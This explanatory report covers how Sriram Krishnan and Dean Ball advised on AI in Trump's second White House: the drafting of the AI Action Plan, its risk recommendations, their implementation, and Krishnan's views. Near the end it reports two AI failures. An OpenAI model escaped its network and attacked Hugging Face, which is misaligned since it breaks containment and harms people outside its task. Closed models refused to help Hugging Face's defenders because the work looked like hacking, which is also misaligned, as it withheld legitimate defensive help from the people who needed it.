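# Sriram Krishnan, Dean Ball and AI policy advising in Trump's second White House

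## The advisers, their offices and their powers

Sriram Krishnan and Dean Ball were senior advisers on artificial intelligence (AI) in the White House during Donald Trump's second term. Krishnan served from January 2025 to the end of June 2026. Ball served only from April to August 2025, but he led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, the strategy that the administration published on 23 July 2025. The plan is a set of recommendations to federal agencies and does not bind them. Neither man could give an agency an order himself, so both relied on the authority of people who could.

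Krishnan worked on products including Microsoft's cloud service Azure, Facebook's advertising network and Twitter's home timeline, according to the Milken Institute's biography *Sriram Krishnan*. In 2021 he became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and opened its first office abroad, in London, with a focus on AI and cryptocurrency. After the 2024 election, Trump picked him as senior policy adviser for AI. The choice set off a controversy over his support for skilled immigration, according to Brady's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* (2026).

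Ball came from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank at George Mason University in Virginia, where he was a research fellow. He also wrote Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy that he had started in early 2024 after a career spent mostly in management. He took an immediate pay cut to make the switch, he recalled in *Know Thyself*, the August 2025 Hyperdimensional post announcing his resignation. He had been writing about AI for little more than a year when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), asked him to lead the drafting of the plan. His title was senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology.

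Ball worked for Kratsios, who ran OSTP and was also assistant to the president for science and technology, a title in the highest of the three grades of presidential assistant. David Sacks, a technology investor, held a separate post as special adviser for AI and crypto, and the press called him the AI czar. Krishnan's place in the hierarchy is less clear. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes him, alongside Sacks, as one of the "key architects" of the administration's AI agenda. That is good evidence that the two worked together, but it doesn't show whether Sacks was formally his superior.

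Sacks left the czar post before Krishnan left his. Patricia Miller (2026) dates Sacks's exit to March 2026 in *Sriram Krishnan Steps Down, Leaving Impact on AI Policy in the U.S.*, and Axios reported that Sacks went to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory panel drawn largely from outside government.

### The Executive Office of the President

People in Washington who say "the White House" usually mean the Executive Office of the President (EOP), the group of offices that serve the president directly. It includes the National Security Council, the National Economic Council, the Office of Management and Budget and OSTP. Ball described the EOP in an essay for Hyperdimensional a month after he left, putting its staff at about 1,800, a number he took from Wikipedia and suspected was too high for the Trump administration. Hardly any of the staff work in the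 White House itself, and most have desks in two office blocks beside it, as Ball did.

Everyone who works in the White House complex gains some of the president's standing, whatever their actual authority. An outsider who has traded text messages with a junior employee of the Executive Office of the President will tell colleagues that he spoke with "the White House", even if the employee isn't allowed to walk around the West Wing without an escort.

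Most White House components have almost no authority of their own. Ball wrote that, apart from the National Security Council and the budget office, they mostly have no statutory powers beyond giving advice: "They have no shalls at their disposal, only shoulds." OSTP controls no budget, and a policy can usually reach the president without passing through it. Departments and agencies run programmes, award grants and issue licences. OSTP advisers have no power comparable to that of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed a letter in June 2026 imposing export controls on the AI company Anthropic. The dispute ended with the company's Fable and Mythos models offline, Axios reported.

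An OSTP adviser can approve other people's texts. In Hyperdimensional, Ball gives the example of a State Department official who will speak in Indonesia tomorrow and needs OSTP to approve the remarks within two hours. On the same morning, a department wants advice on spending $27 million, three foreign delegations are on their way, and 27 lobbyists and interest groups have asked for meetings. On the first day an adviser may have 20 or 30 minutes to think about such requests, but by the end of the first month he has five, with luck, which makes the right of approval worth little.

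Ball was more suspicious of some of these requests. In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he described memos that arrived with a two-hour deadline and none of the background needed to judge them. He called this the "deep state" at work, meaning career officials doing as they pleased. He may be right, but a very small office that receives paperwork from everybody would have much the same experience even if the officials were perfectly loyal.

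Unlike staff in some other White House offices, OSTP staff are covered by the Freedom of Information Act, because their office legally counts as an agency. The president's opponents can therefore ask to read what OSTP staff write on official devices, except for classified material. This was a real change for Ball, who was used to publishing half-formed ideas in his newsletter and correcting them in public.

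### What an adviser has in place of formal power

Ball prepared for the job by tracking down former OSTP staff from every administration back to Bill Clinton's second term and asking them how they had managed. From them, and then from doing the work, he learned a handful of ways to get things done without authority.

The most valuable is a mandate from the president. Within days of the inauguration, OSTP received the lead role in writing the Action Plan. An agency risks little by ignoring an adviser's email, but it risks more by ignoring a document the president asked for by name. The mandate was already in place when Ball arrived in April. This was very lucky for a new staff member, and it is one reason to be careful about generalising from his case.

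Along with the mandate, Ball received the job of "holding the pen," which in government means keeping the master copy of a text. When agencies send in conflicting comments, whoever has the master copy decides which wording to use. Ball told Statecraft that he personally held the pen for the great majority of the process. This is the closest an adviser comes to making a decision, but the decision is only about wording, and each agency still had to consent to the passages that concerned it.

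A staff member without a mandate can still make himself useful. Ball found that "no one cares" about titles, though he had assumed he would need a promotion to special assistant to the president, the lowest of the three grades, before anyone listened to him. Below the very top, influence depended on who was invited to meetings, and people invited those who had helped them before. This favored an AI adviser, because many officials had no settled way of thinking about AI and needed someone to explain it quickly. Ball estimated that a White House chief of staff can look about ten days ahead, so an answer today is more useful than a better one next month. He also took the advice of an earlier Statecraft guest and visited the agencies he would deal with most.

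These methods work on people who are willing to be helped. When an agency stalled, Ball would find out what was blocking the work and try to settle it with the agency directly. If that failed, the adviser needed "top cover", a senior person who would intervene, which in practice meant calling the chief of staff. Deadlines also help. If the president is scheduled to speak about a project, it tends to be ready by then because no official wants to be responsible for a missing part.

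These are one insider's recollections, and Ball gave them within weeks of leaving, when he was full of admiration for his colleagues and had a successful document to his name. He did criticize himself, calling the first interagency meeting he ran (a meeting of the agencies that a draft policy affects) a disaster that a more experienced West Wing colleague rescued. Statecraft's interviewer pointed out that Tom Kalil, second in command at OSTP under Barack Obama, had worked by very similar rules, including "Own the paper" and a standing instruction to solve other people's problems for them. That two such different administrations produced the same advice suggests that it follows more from the weakness of the office than from anything peculiar to Trump's White House.

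### The National Security Council reorganisation

OSTP is weak partly in comparison with the National Security Council (NSC). Ball said that in most administrations OSTP is the "little brother" of the NSC, which has more staff and hard power and leads most of the important policy work. The usual advice to OSTP staff is to befriend their NSC counterparts and take on some of their work. Ball did this for about his first month.

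In late May 2025, Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, who was also in charge of the council, reorganised it. Much of the change affected its technology work. OSTP took over by default the policy processes it had been sharing with the council, and Ball took over anything "vaguely AI-related". If he inherited a half-finished executive order, for instance, he had to send the draft to every agency that would have to carry it out and work out with them what it should say.

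Ball's own assessment in Statecraft is that this strengthened OSTP inside the White House but perhaps weakened it in dealings with the departments. When all the assistants to the president agree on something, even a cabinet secretary finds it hard to hold out and will at least have to compromise. With the National Security Council no longer taking part, that coalition had lost its most powerful member.

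The office was also very small. Ball thought it had 25 or 30 people when he left, and former staff had told him it had about 150 under Joe Biden, though he said he had no exact numbers. He argued that the smaller office got considerably more done because large staffs fight over territory. If OSTP had ten people for biosecurity and ten for biotechnology, he said, they would spend their days disputing which is which. The Biden figure is hearsay, and Ball was judging his own team's output. His argument also applies better to writing a plan than to carrying one out. When the interviewer pressed him on how so few people would keep dozens of agencies to their tasks, Ball accepted that OSTP would need more staff.

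He saw the small staff as part of Trump's wider preference for governing through cabinet secretaries he knows well rather than through White House staff. In his account, a rule on chip exports belongs to the Commerce Department, and the White House mostly leaves it there. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic a year later fits that description well.

### Departures and successors

Ball resigned in August 2025, less than a month after the plan came out. In Hyperdimensional, he denied any policy disagreement or pressure and said he left mainly because he doubted he was the right person to drive the plan's day-to-day implementation. He also believed he could do more for AI policy from outside, where he could write in public again, and he cited family. He told Statecraft that the plan calls for intelligence agencies to monitor Chinese AI companies, but that getting an agency to act takes years of relationships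 there, and knowing how a language model works is little help. He had barely begun to work with the agencies. He had also concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas, because advisers have no time to think and must arrive with their ideas ready. He joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, as a senior fellow, and has since taken a job at OpenAI.

Krishnan announced on X on 6 June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month, take a break, and then work on "some of the large challenges facing America on AI", as quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Sriram Krishnan to Leave White House AI Advisory Role* (2026). He gave no reason for leaving, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reported that he planned to found an outside institution and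 continue influencing AI policy from there. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the institution. The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that he was raising about $500 million to invest in established AI companies.

No single person took over his work. In mid-June Axios listed Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as the people now in charge of AI policy, along with Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan on AI policy in Congress and on overriding state AI laws with federal law. Accounts of Wiles's role differ. Axios wrote that she had not usually been involved from day to day. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, published after she had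 left the job, calls her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, a period that reaches back roughly to Sacks's exit. Both may be right if her role grew over the summer.

The czar post was still open in September. On the 22nd, Gold and Talcott reported that Bessent was a candidate (*Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'*, 2026). A week later, Trump said that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would be good at the job (Curi, *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar*, 2026). On 4 October he gave Clayton the title and made him head of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, is co-chair.

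The group has 120 days to do its work, and its members disagree. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described Bessent and Wiles as quietly encouraging some oversight of AI models, and Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael as wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Sacks had left the czar post about six months earlier. Clayton, unlike Krishnan or Ball, directs agencies. He lost one of the group's main supporters of oversight on 6 November, when Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff (White House, *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff*, 2026).

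## How the AI Action Plan was written and what it says about risk

### From the order to the first draft

The AI Action Plan began as a single paragraph in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days into his term. The order gave Kratsios, Sacks and the president's national security adviser 180 days to send him a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Rubio held the adviser's post by the time the plan came out. The order didn't put any of the three in charge of the others. By Ball's account, OSTP's lead role came separately.

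The order gave officials 180 days, until 22 July, to submit a plan to the president, but set no date for publishing it. The administration published the plan on 23 July, so the officials may still have met the deadline.

OSTP also asked the public what the plan should contain, and received a little over 10,000 comments. Ball told Statecraft that some were extremely useful, including detailed proposals on power for data centres, a subject he had to learn quickly. Others came from groups he had never connected with AI, such as dairy farmers. He wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he had too few recommendations he felt sure of.

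Ball wrote the first draft in roughly his first two weeks, drawing mostly on research he had done before he joined the government. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that this draft was not very different from the final document, and he told Statecraft that by late April the text was about 75% the same as the published version. These are only Ball's impressions, but if they are roughly right, the plan is largely what he and his colleagues thought in April, and the agencies changed fairly little in the two and a half months or so they had to revise it.

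### Clearance in pieces

Ball could design the clearance process himself because the plan only made recommendations. He decided against sending the full draft to everyone because it touched on almost everything the government does. A grumpy official with 30 years' service might comment on any page, and Ball would not know how seriously to take him. The process could also drag on, and the draft would be more likely to leak if every department had the full text.

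Ball divided the plan by objective for agency review. It has 30 objectives, each with a short explanation and a bulleted list of recommended actions. He sent an agency the explanation and full list for any objective that mentioned it or in which it had a clear stake, even if only one bullet concerned it. The Commerce Department, which appears throughout, saw nearly the whole plan. Ball compared the result to 20 or maybe 40 interagency processes running in parallel. The other White House offices received the complete text about a month ahead. Agencies received it at the last minute, and even then Ball asked them to approve only their own bullets.

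Ball also used AI to simulate the process beforehand. He would give a model a draft recommendation, have it produce the objections an agency was likely to raise, and then change the text or at least prepare an answer. When a veteran of the National Science Foundation told him that something wasn't feasible, he had already thought about why. This was sensible preparation, but a model can supply only the predictable objections, not those that depend on knowing that a programme has lost its staff or that an agency tried the same thing four years ago and failed.

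Much of the remaining work was persuasion, and Ball said that no agency's leadership was surprised by what the plan asked of it.

The method was fast and kept the number of complete copies small, but it left out a review by subject experts who could see how the parts fitted together. The plan encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Twenty pages later it warns that the most powerful models may help people to build biological or nuclear weapons. These passages are in tension because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Energy and Defense Departments, which know about weapons, are named only in the later passage. Under Ball's rule, they would have seen the earlier one only if he judged that they had a stake in it. The National Security Council saw the whole text and could have raised the problem, though Rubio was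 reorganising the council at about that time.

Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the launch. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* lists them as Order 14318 on permits for data centres, Order 14319 on "woke AI" in government purchasing and Order 14320 on AI exports. Ball also led the drafting of these orders and put them through their own interagency processes. Executive orders bind agencies, so parts of the plan on construction, procurement and exports became binding immediately. None of the orders made the plan's main recommendations on AI risk binding.

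### Who wrote it

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan. Ball describes himself on his website as its "primary staff drafter" (Ball, in *Biography*). He wrote in Hyperdimensional that he started from a blank page but was not the sole author, "not by a mile".

Krishnan claims a larger but less specific role. When he announced his departure in June 2026, he counted "architecting and publishing" the plan among his achievements, in the words of *Indian-American AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan to Leave White House*, by the news agency IANS (2026). Sacks replied that Krishnan had co-authored it. Krishnan's Milken Institute biography calls him "a key architect" of the plan, and on launch day Fortune (2025) credited Sacks and Krishnan with producing it. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks officials' ties to industry, lists the plan among several policies he helped draft.

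None of these sources connects Krishnan with a particular passage, draft or meeting. The most direct testimony comes from Krishnan and his close colleague Sacks, both speaking on the occasion of a farewell. Krishnan arrived in January, about three months before Ball, which gave him time to influence the plan's aims before anyone wrote it. Ball started with a blank page, which suggests that he inherited no draft, though he may have been given instructions. Ball doesn't mention Krishnan in either of his accounts of the drafting, but he had promised to leave colleagues' names out of the essay, so the omission is only weak evidence that Krishnan wasn't involved. The most likely reading is that Ball wrote most of the words and Krishnan had a share in the direction, though how large a share is unknown.

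### The passages on risk

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars. The first is about innovation, and would remove regulations and speed up the use of AI in business, science and government. The second covers data centres, chip factories and other infrastructure, including the electricity to run them. The third is about diplomacy and security, and would have the US sell the American AI stack (chips, models and applications as one package) to allies while keeping advanced chips from rivals. The plan has no chapter on risk. The introduction includes a promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and the recommendations about risk are spread over all three pillars.

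The plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." Engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, start a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to make it fail). The plan also recommends prioritising these topics in the next national research strategy and having agencies run a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems.

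The AI Action Plan justifies this research on military grounds. Commanders can't use a system where lives are at stake if they can't predict what it will do. People who fear that advanced AI will escape human control want much the same research, but the plan doesn't mention that fear.

A section on evaluations, or tests of what a model can do and how reliably, is mostly about building expertise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, would publish guidelines so that agencies could test their own systems. CAISI would hold meetings for agencies and researchers at least twice a year, and the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would pay for places to try out new systems under realistic conditions. One sentence goes further and suggests that regulators should eventually explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, which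 is notable in a plan that opens with an attack on red tape.

The passage on national security comes closest to what researchers mean by catastrophic risk. The AI Action Plan says the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It argues that because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models today are a preview of what its adversaries will have soon. It therefore recommends that CAISI test frontier models for these dangers "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It also recommends that CAISI examine foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) and other malicious behaviour, and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers to do the work.

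The plan is more specific on biosecurity. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer might order the parts of a dangerous virus. The White House proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. It wanted enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation", under which a supplier simply declares that it screens. OSTP would also convene companies and government to create a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

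The recommendations on incident response are based on the assumption that some AI systems will fail. NIST and CAISI would work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of emergency response teams. The government would extend its existing cyberattack handbooks to cover AI systems, and security officers would have to consult their agencies' AI officers. Under a related recommendation, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre through which operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure share information about AI threats.

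The government is responsible for almost all of these tasks. CAISI's testing depends on developers' cooperation, and no recommendation would require a company to provide pre-release access. The only firm requirement these passages place on anyone outside government applies to laboratories that buy DNA.

### Reception and criticism

Ball had expected critics on all sides to complain that the plan gave risk too much attention, gave it too little, or focused on the wrong risks, and he was surprised by how well it was received. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, has a collection of approving statements, including one from Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who called the plan "quite strong". Companies stood to gain from much of the plan, so their praise isn't very informative. The good reception was still useful to OSTP. Ball said that in his last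 two or three weeks, officials who wanted to carry out the plan began asking for the office's views.

Critics objected mainly to a few passages. The plan recommends that the budget office work with agencies to ensure they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary money for AI, and limit that money if the state's rules might make it less effective. It also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and managing the harms AI can do. Another recommendation would restrict federal contracts to developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

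Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, warned that the provisions on state funding and "objective" models could break up a bipartisan consensus by alienating Republicans who value state autonomy and Democrats who worry about misinformation and bias. The plan's drafters had partly anticipated the complaint about states. They wrote in the section on state funding that the government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". But they didn't explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one, so a state legislature couldn't know in advance whether a bill would cost it funding. An executive order in December 2025 took the challenge to state laws much further.

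The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a different criticism. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published five days after the launch, argued that the plan overlooked "several high-stakes gaps" where the government might have to do more. The first was interpretability, since even the people who design advanced AI don't fully understand how it works. Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, described a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan.

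Neither description is quite right. The plan devotes a section to the problem, so it can hardly have overlooked it. But that section specifies no funding amount, and Ball told Statecraft that the recommendations were for things agencies could do with their existing legal powers and budgets. AEI's broader point, that the government might need to be more active, therefore still holds. Asked about the plan's vaguer parts, Ball said that it was a snapshot and that three months had not been long enough to work out every idea.

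### What the agencies did

The fullest account of the plan's implementation is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of public evidence up to 27 August 2026 by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Of the 103 recommendations it counted, the administration had completed seven and partly implemented 54, and work was in progress on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33.

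The plan has 103 bulleted recommendations, of which 102 are distinct, because one on building national-security tests for AI appears word for word in two places. Ball speaks of "more than 90" recommendations, which is true of either number and probably doesn't reflect a different count. The Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) used the same figure at the launch. Somebody may have settled on the phrase before the last bullets were added, though Ball hasn't explained it.

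The audit found that about 59% of the recommendations were complete or partly implemented, which supports the claim that the government has been busy. But the auditors counted a recommendation as complete when an agency had produced a public "administrative output", such as a guideline or a purchasing scheme. The 33 unverified recommendations may include secret work as well as work that nobody has begun. The auditors found that departments did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and less well on those that required money, construction or the agreement of other governments. The new export programme, for example, had attracted 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any package as a priority.

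Risk also played a small part in the official account of progress. The Wilson Center reports that when Kratsios testified to the House Science Committee in January 2026, he reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

Even so, CAISI carried out many of the plan's recommendations for it. By late August it had published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, made jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center took this work as evidence of "an operating evaluation function rather than a single report". But all three models are Chinese, so the results bear on the recommendation to examine adversaries' systems and reveal little about how CAISI tests American frontier models with their developers. The auditors also could not find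 out whether any agency had used the results to decide what to buy or how to protect infrastructure.

The DNA-screening rules took much longer. An earlier executive order had told OSTP to revise or replace the government's 2024 screening framework within 90 days, so the plan was partly repeating an instruction to Ball's own office. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still couldn't determine whether OSTP had complied. A month later, the Wilson Center's auditors found no replacement with the promised enforcement and no system for sharing information about suspicious customers. The 2024 framework remained in force, with the reliance on suppliers' own attestations that the plan had set out to end.

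The White House released a new policy on 5 November 2026, ten weeks after the audit closed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), recipients of federal life-sciences funding must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order. NIST has to write the standards and the tests. 王 (2026), summarizing coverage by the journal *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported that the requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, with the last in October 2027, more than two years after the plan.

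Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that moving from voluntary screening to verified screening was real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that suppliers need to screen only sequences of 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) or more. Somebody could order shorter pieces from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, and laboratories already have many older machines.

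Buyers without federal funding are under no obligation. This gap dates from the plan itself, in which the White House proposed the requirement only for institutions that receive federal research money. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, calls the new system workable and argues that Congress should use existing legislative text to extend screening to everyone else.

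## Krishnan's policy work and his views on AI risk

### Exports, state laws and early access

After the AI Action Plan came out, Krishnan travelled abroad to promote its third pillar, the sale of the American AI stack to other countries. In September 2025 he attended the signing of a technology agreement with Britain, for which American firms pledged more than $40 billion of investment. By December the US had paused its commitments to Britain in a dispute over food safety, online safety and digital taxes. At India's AI Impact Summit in 2026, Krishnan told the European Union to be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism". The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports his attendance at the signing and his remarks in India, but doesn't show that he negotiated anything.

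Krishnan also defended the administration's chip exports. Introducing him on *Inside White House AI Policy*, an episode of the podcast Law, disrupted recorded on 28 July 2026, the lawyer John Quinn said Krishnan had worked closely with the Commerce Department on export controls. Hosts often take such introductions from the guest's own biography, so this may be Krishnan's description of himself.

The Revolving Door Project says Krishnan helped draft Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025 to push back against state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so this one puts pressure on states instead. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* explains that it directs the federal government to challenge state laws and gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to list the "onerous" ones. The order also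 threatens to withhold some federal broadband money. It requires the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state that makes developers alter a model's "truthful outputs" might be requiring them to deceive customers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) doubted that these tools were as strong as they looked, because the government's power to withhold money depends on the statute behind each programme and the commission's policy would not override state law.

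Only Congress could settle the matter, and in March 2026 the White House sent it a National AI Policy Framework, an outline for a national law that would replace the state ones. Krishnan listed the framework among his achievements when he announced his departure, according to ANI's *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (2026). He sums it up as four Cs (creators' rights, communities near data centres, children, and censorship), which don't include catastrophic risk. He told Quinn that the executive order already protects people in these areas until Congress acts. That overstates what the order does, because an instruction to contest state laws gives a songwriter or a child no new protection.

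The evidence for Krishnan's involvement is weakest for the pre-release access agreements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The Next Web credits Krishnan with helping to broker the deals. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the same agreements without mentioning him. It attributes the administration's change of mood to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. The White House was worried enough to oppose Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120. If Krishnan did help broker the agreements, they are probably his most important work on AI risk, but the evidence for his role comes from one outlet.

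### A race for market share

Krishnan's thinking about AI policy starts with China. Hours before he started the job, the White House called him in on a guest pass to explain DeepSeek, a Chinese model that seemed to perform very well for very little money. He says the administration's whole outlook, then and since, has been about how to win the AI race with China.

Krishnan defines winning the AI race by how much of the world uses the American stack. "The metric is market share," he said in an onstage interview described in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. One might measure that share by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but Axios pointed out that nobody can easily count them for Chinese systems.

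The choice of metric matters for chip exports. A government that mainly wants the best models has reason to keep its best chips at home, but one that wants the most customers should sell them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued at the same event that selling chips to China is self-defeating, because the chips improve Chinese models that then compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that each sale takes revenue from Huawei and so slows the development of Chinese chips. Both effects are real, but neither man estimated their size. Axios added that if extra revenue helps Huawei build faster, then the administration must be slowing Nvidia down by demanding a cut of its Chinese sales.

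Krishnan's metric also reveals an American weakness. He told Quinn that the US lead is small because developers can build open-weight models that are very close to the frontier. Companies like these models because they are cheap and easy to customise. He said American open-weight models were close to the Chinese ones "but probably not ahead".

### Regulation and the Biden record

If the race is for customers, any delay to a product sets the leader back. Krishnan likes to quote Sacks's advice to let Silicon Valley "cook". While travelling in Europe, he couldn't use Meta's Muse Spark model because, he said, the company had given up on launching it there. He fears the same result in the United States if a start-up has to satisfy 50 states, with California and New York in effect writing the rules for everyone. In August 2025 he complained that "classic deep state Washington thinking" about technology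 focused only on control and risk, as quoted in Transformer's *AI's child safety failures are becoming unignorable*.

Some of the history he uses to support this is wrong. He told Quinn that regulators had not approved a nuclear reactor for more than 30 years before Trump's current term, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. He also said that Biden's AI policy "purely focused on existential risks". Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but it also dealt with workers, civil rights, fraud, privacy and competition. It sought easier visas for AI specialists too, a cause similar to Krishnan's own.

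Krishnan says Trump's early repeal of a Biden executive order restored allies' access to American technology. But the main obstacle was a separate rule, the Framework for AI Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in Biden's last days in office. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and closed models, and it stayed in place after the repeal. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* criticized the new administration for letting it take effect. The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025. Krishnan remembers angry ambassadors at the Paris AI summit that February, and he may well be right, since the rule spared 18 close partners most of its limits on chips but did not include Poland, a NATO member, among them.

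His account of California's SB 1047 is even less accurate. He said the bill "essentially tried to ban open source across the country" by making chief executives criminally liable for what their models did. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 neither banned open source nor created that criminal liability. It required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths, with civil penalties for violations. An earlier draft had made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which is probably where the talk of criminal liability began, but legislators removed that provision. Krishnan was exaggerating a reasonable worry. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a duty of care might have persuaded some large developers not to publish theirs.

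### More technology as the answer to risk

Krishnan says the Action Plan contains a lot about AI risk and that officials often discussed the subject in private. He thinks the best way to handle the risks is "more technology, more innovation".

His best example is an accident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its network and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models for help with the defence, but Krishnan says the models refused because the work looked like hacking. A Chinese open-weight model did the work instead. Krishnan concluded that closed models refuse too much and that America needs better open ones.

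That is a fair lesson about defence, but the accident began when a company lost control of its own system, and a better defensive model at Hugging Face would not have prevented it. Krishnan did call it perhaps one of the first cases of a model escaping containment, then went back to the merits of open weights. Open models also help attackers. According to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, by August the White House planned to bring open models into its testing framework once their hacking abilities matched those of Mythos.

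Krishnan accepts that the government should step in for a very small number of models with advanced hacking "and, you know, other capabilities", and elsewhere he mentions biology. He thinks officials should see such models perhaps a few days before hostile users do, so that they can repair critical systems first. He borrows an example from Vice President JD Vance, that Microsoft and Apple can look after themselves but a water treatment plant in Indiana may have hardly any security budget. The threats he describes come from people, from a teenager in Eastern Europe to a foreign government, and he proposes nothing for a model that causes harm without anyone asking it to.

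### The remark about AGI

In 2025 Krishnan didn't think AI was about to become far more capable, and a short list of threats makes more sense on that view. He wrote on X that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and a distraction, and was "now effectively proven wrong". He made the remark about ten months before the July 2026 *Financial Times* interview to which some summaries attribute it. Transformer quoted it just before Labor Day 2025, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) discussed it on 9 September in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*.

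OpenAI had released GPT-5 in early August, and many people were disappointed. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) described executives who had recently promised AGI and now found the term unhelpful; Sacks called AGI "overhyped". Ball, who had recently left government, said most people in the administration thought an explosion of self-improving AI was unlikely. Transformer took Krishnan's post as confirmation.

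The inference was weak even then, because one company's product can't refute a forecast about the next several years. Mowshowitz argued that GPT-5 was roughly on the existing trend and that OpenAI had built it for efficiency, not size. Another OpenAI model had already won gold at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. He conceded that Krishnan had a point if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. Krishnan had promised to write about his reasons separately, but in September GPT-5 was still the only reason Mowshowitz had heard.

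Krishnan was right in the narrow sense that AGI did not arrive within a year, but his post proved a poor guide to policy. By the following spring, Mythos could find and exploit software flaws so well that his own colleagues wanted to restrict it. In July 2026 he told Quinn that models would keep improving at a faster rate, with consequences that countries were "only now starting to wake up to". That view is hard to reconcile with his earlier post, which he didn't mention.

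### "There will not be an FDA for AI"

Krishnan made a different prediction in the *Financial Times* interview, published on 3 July 2026: "There will not be an FDA for AI." The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Krishnan promised that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" was "never, never going to happen under President Trump", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*.

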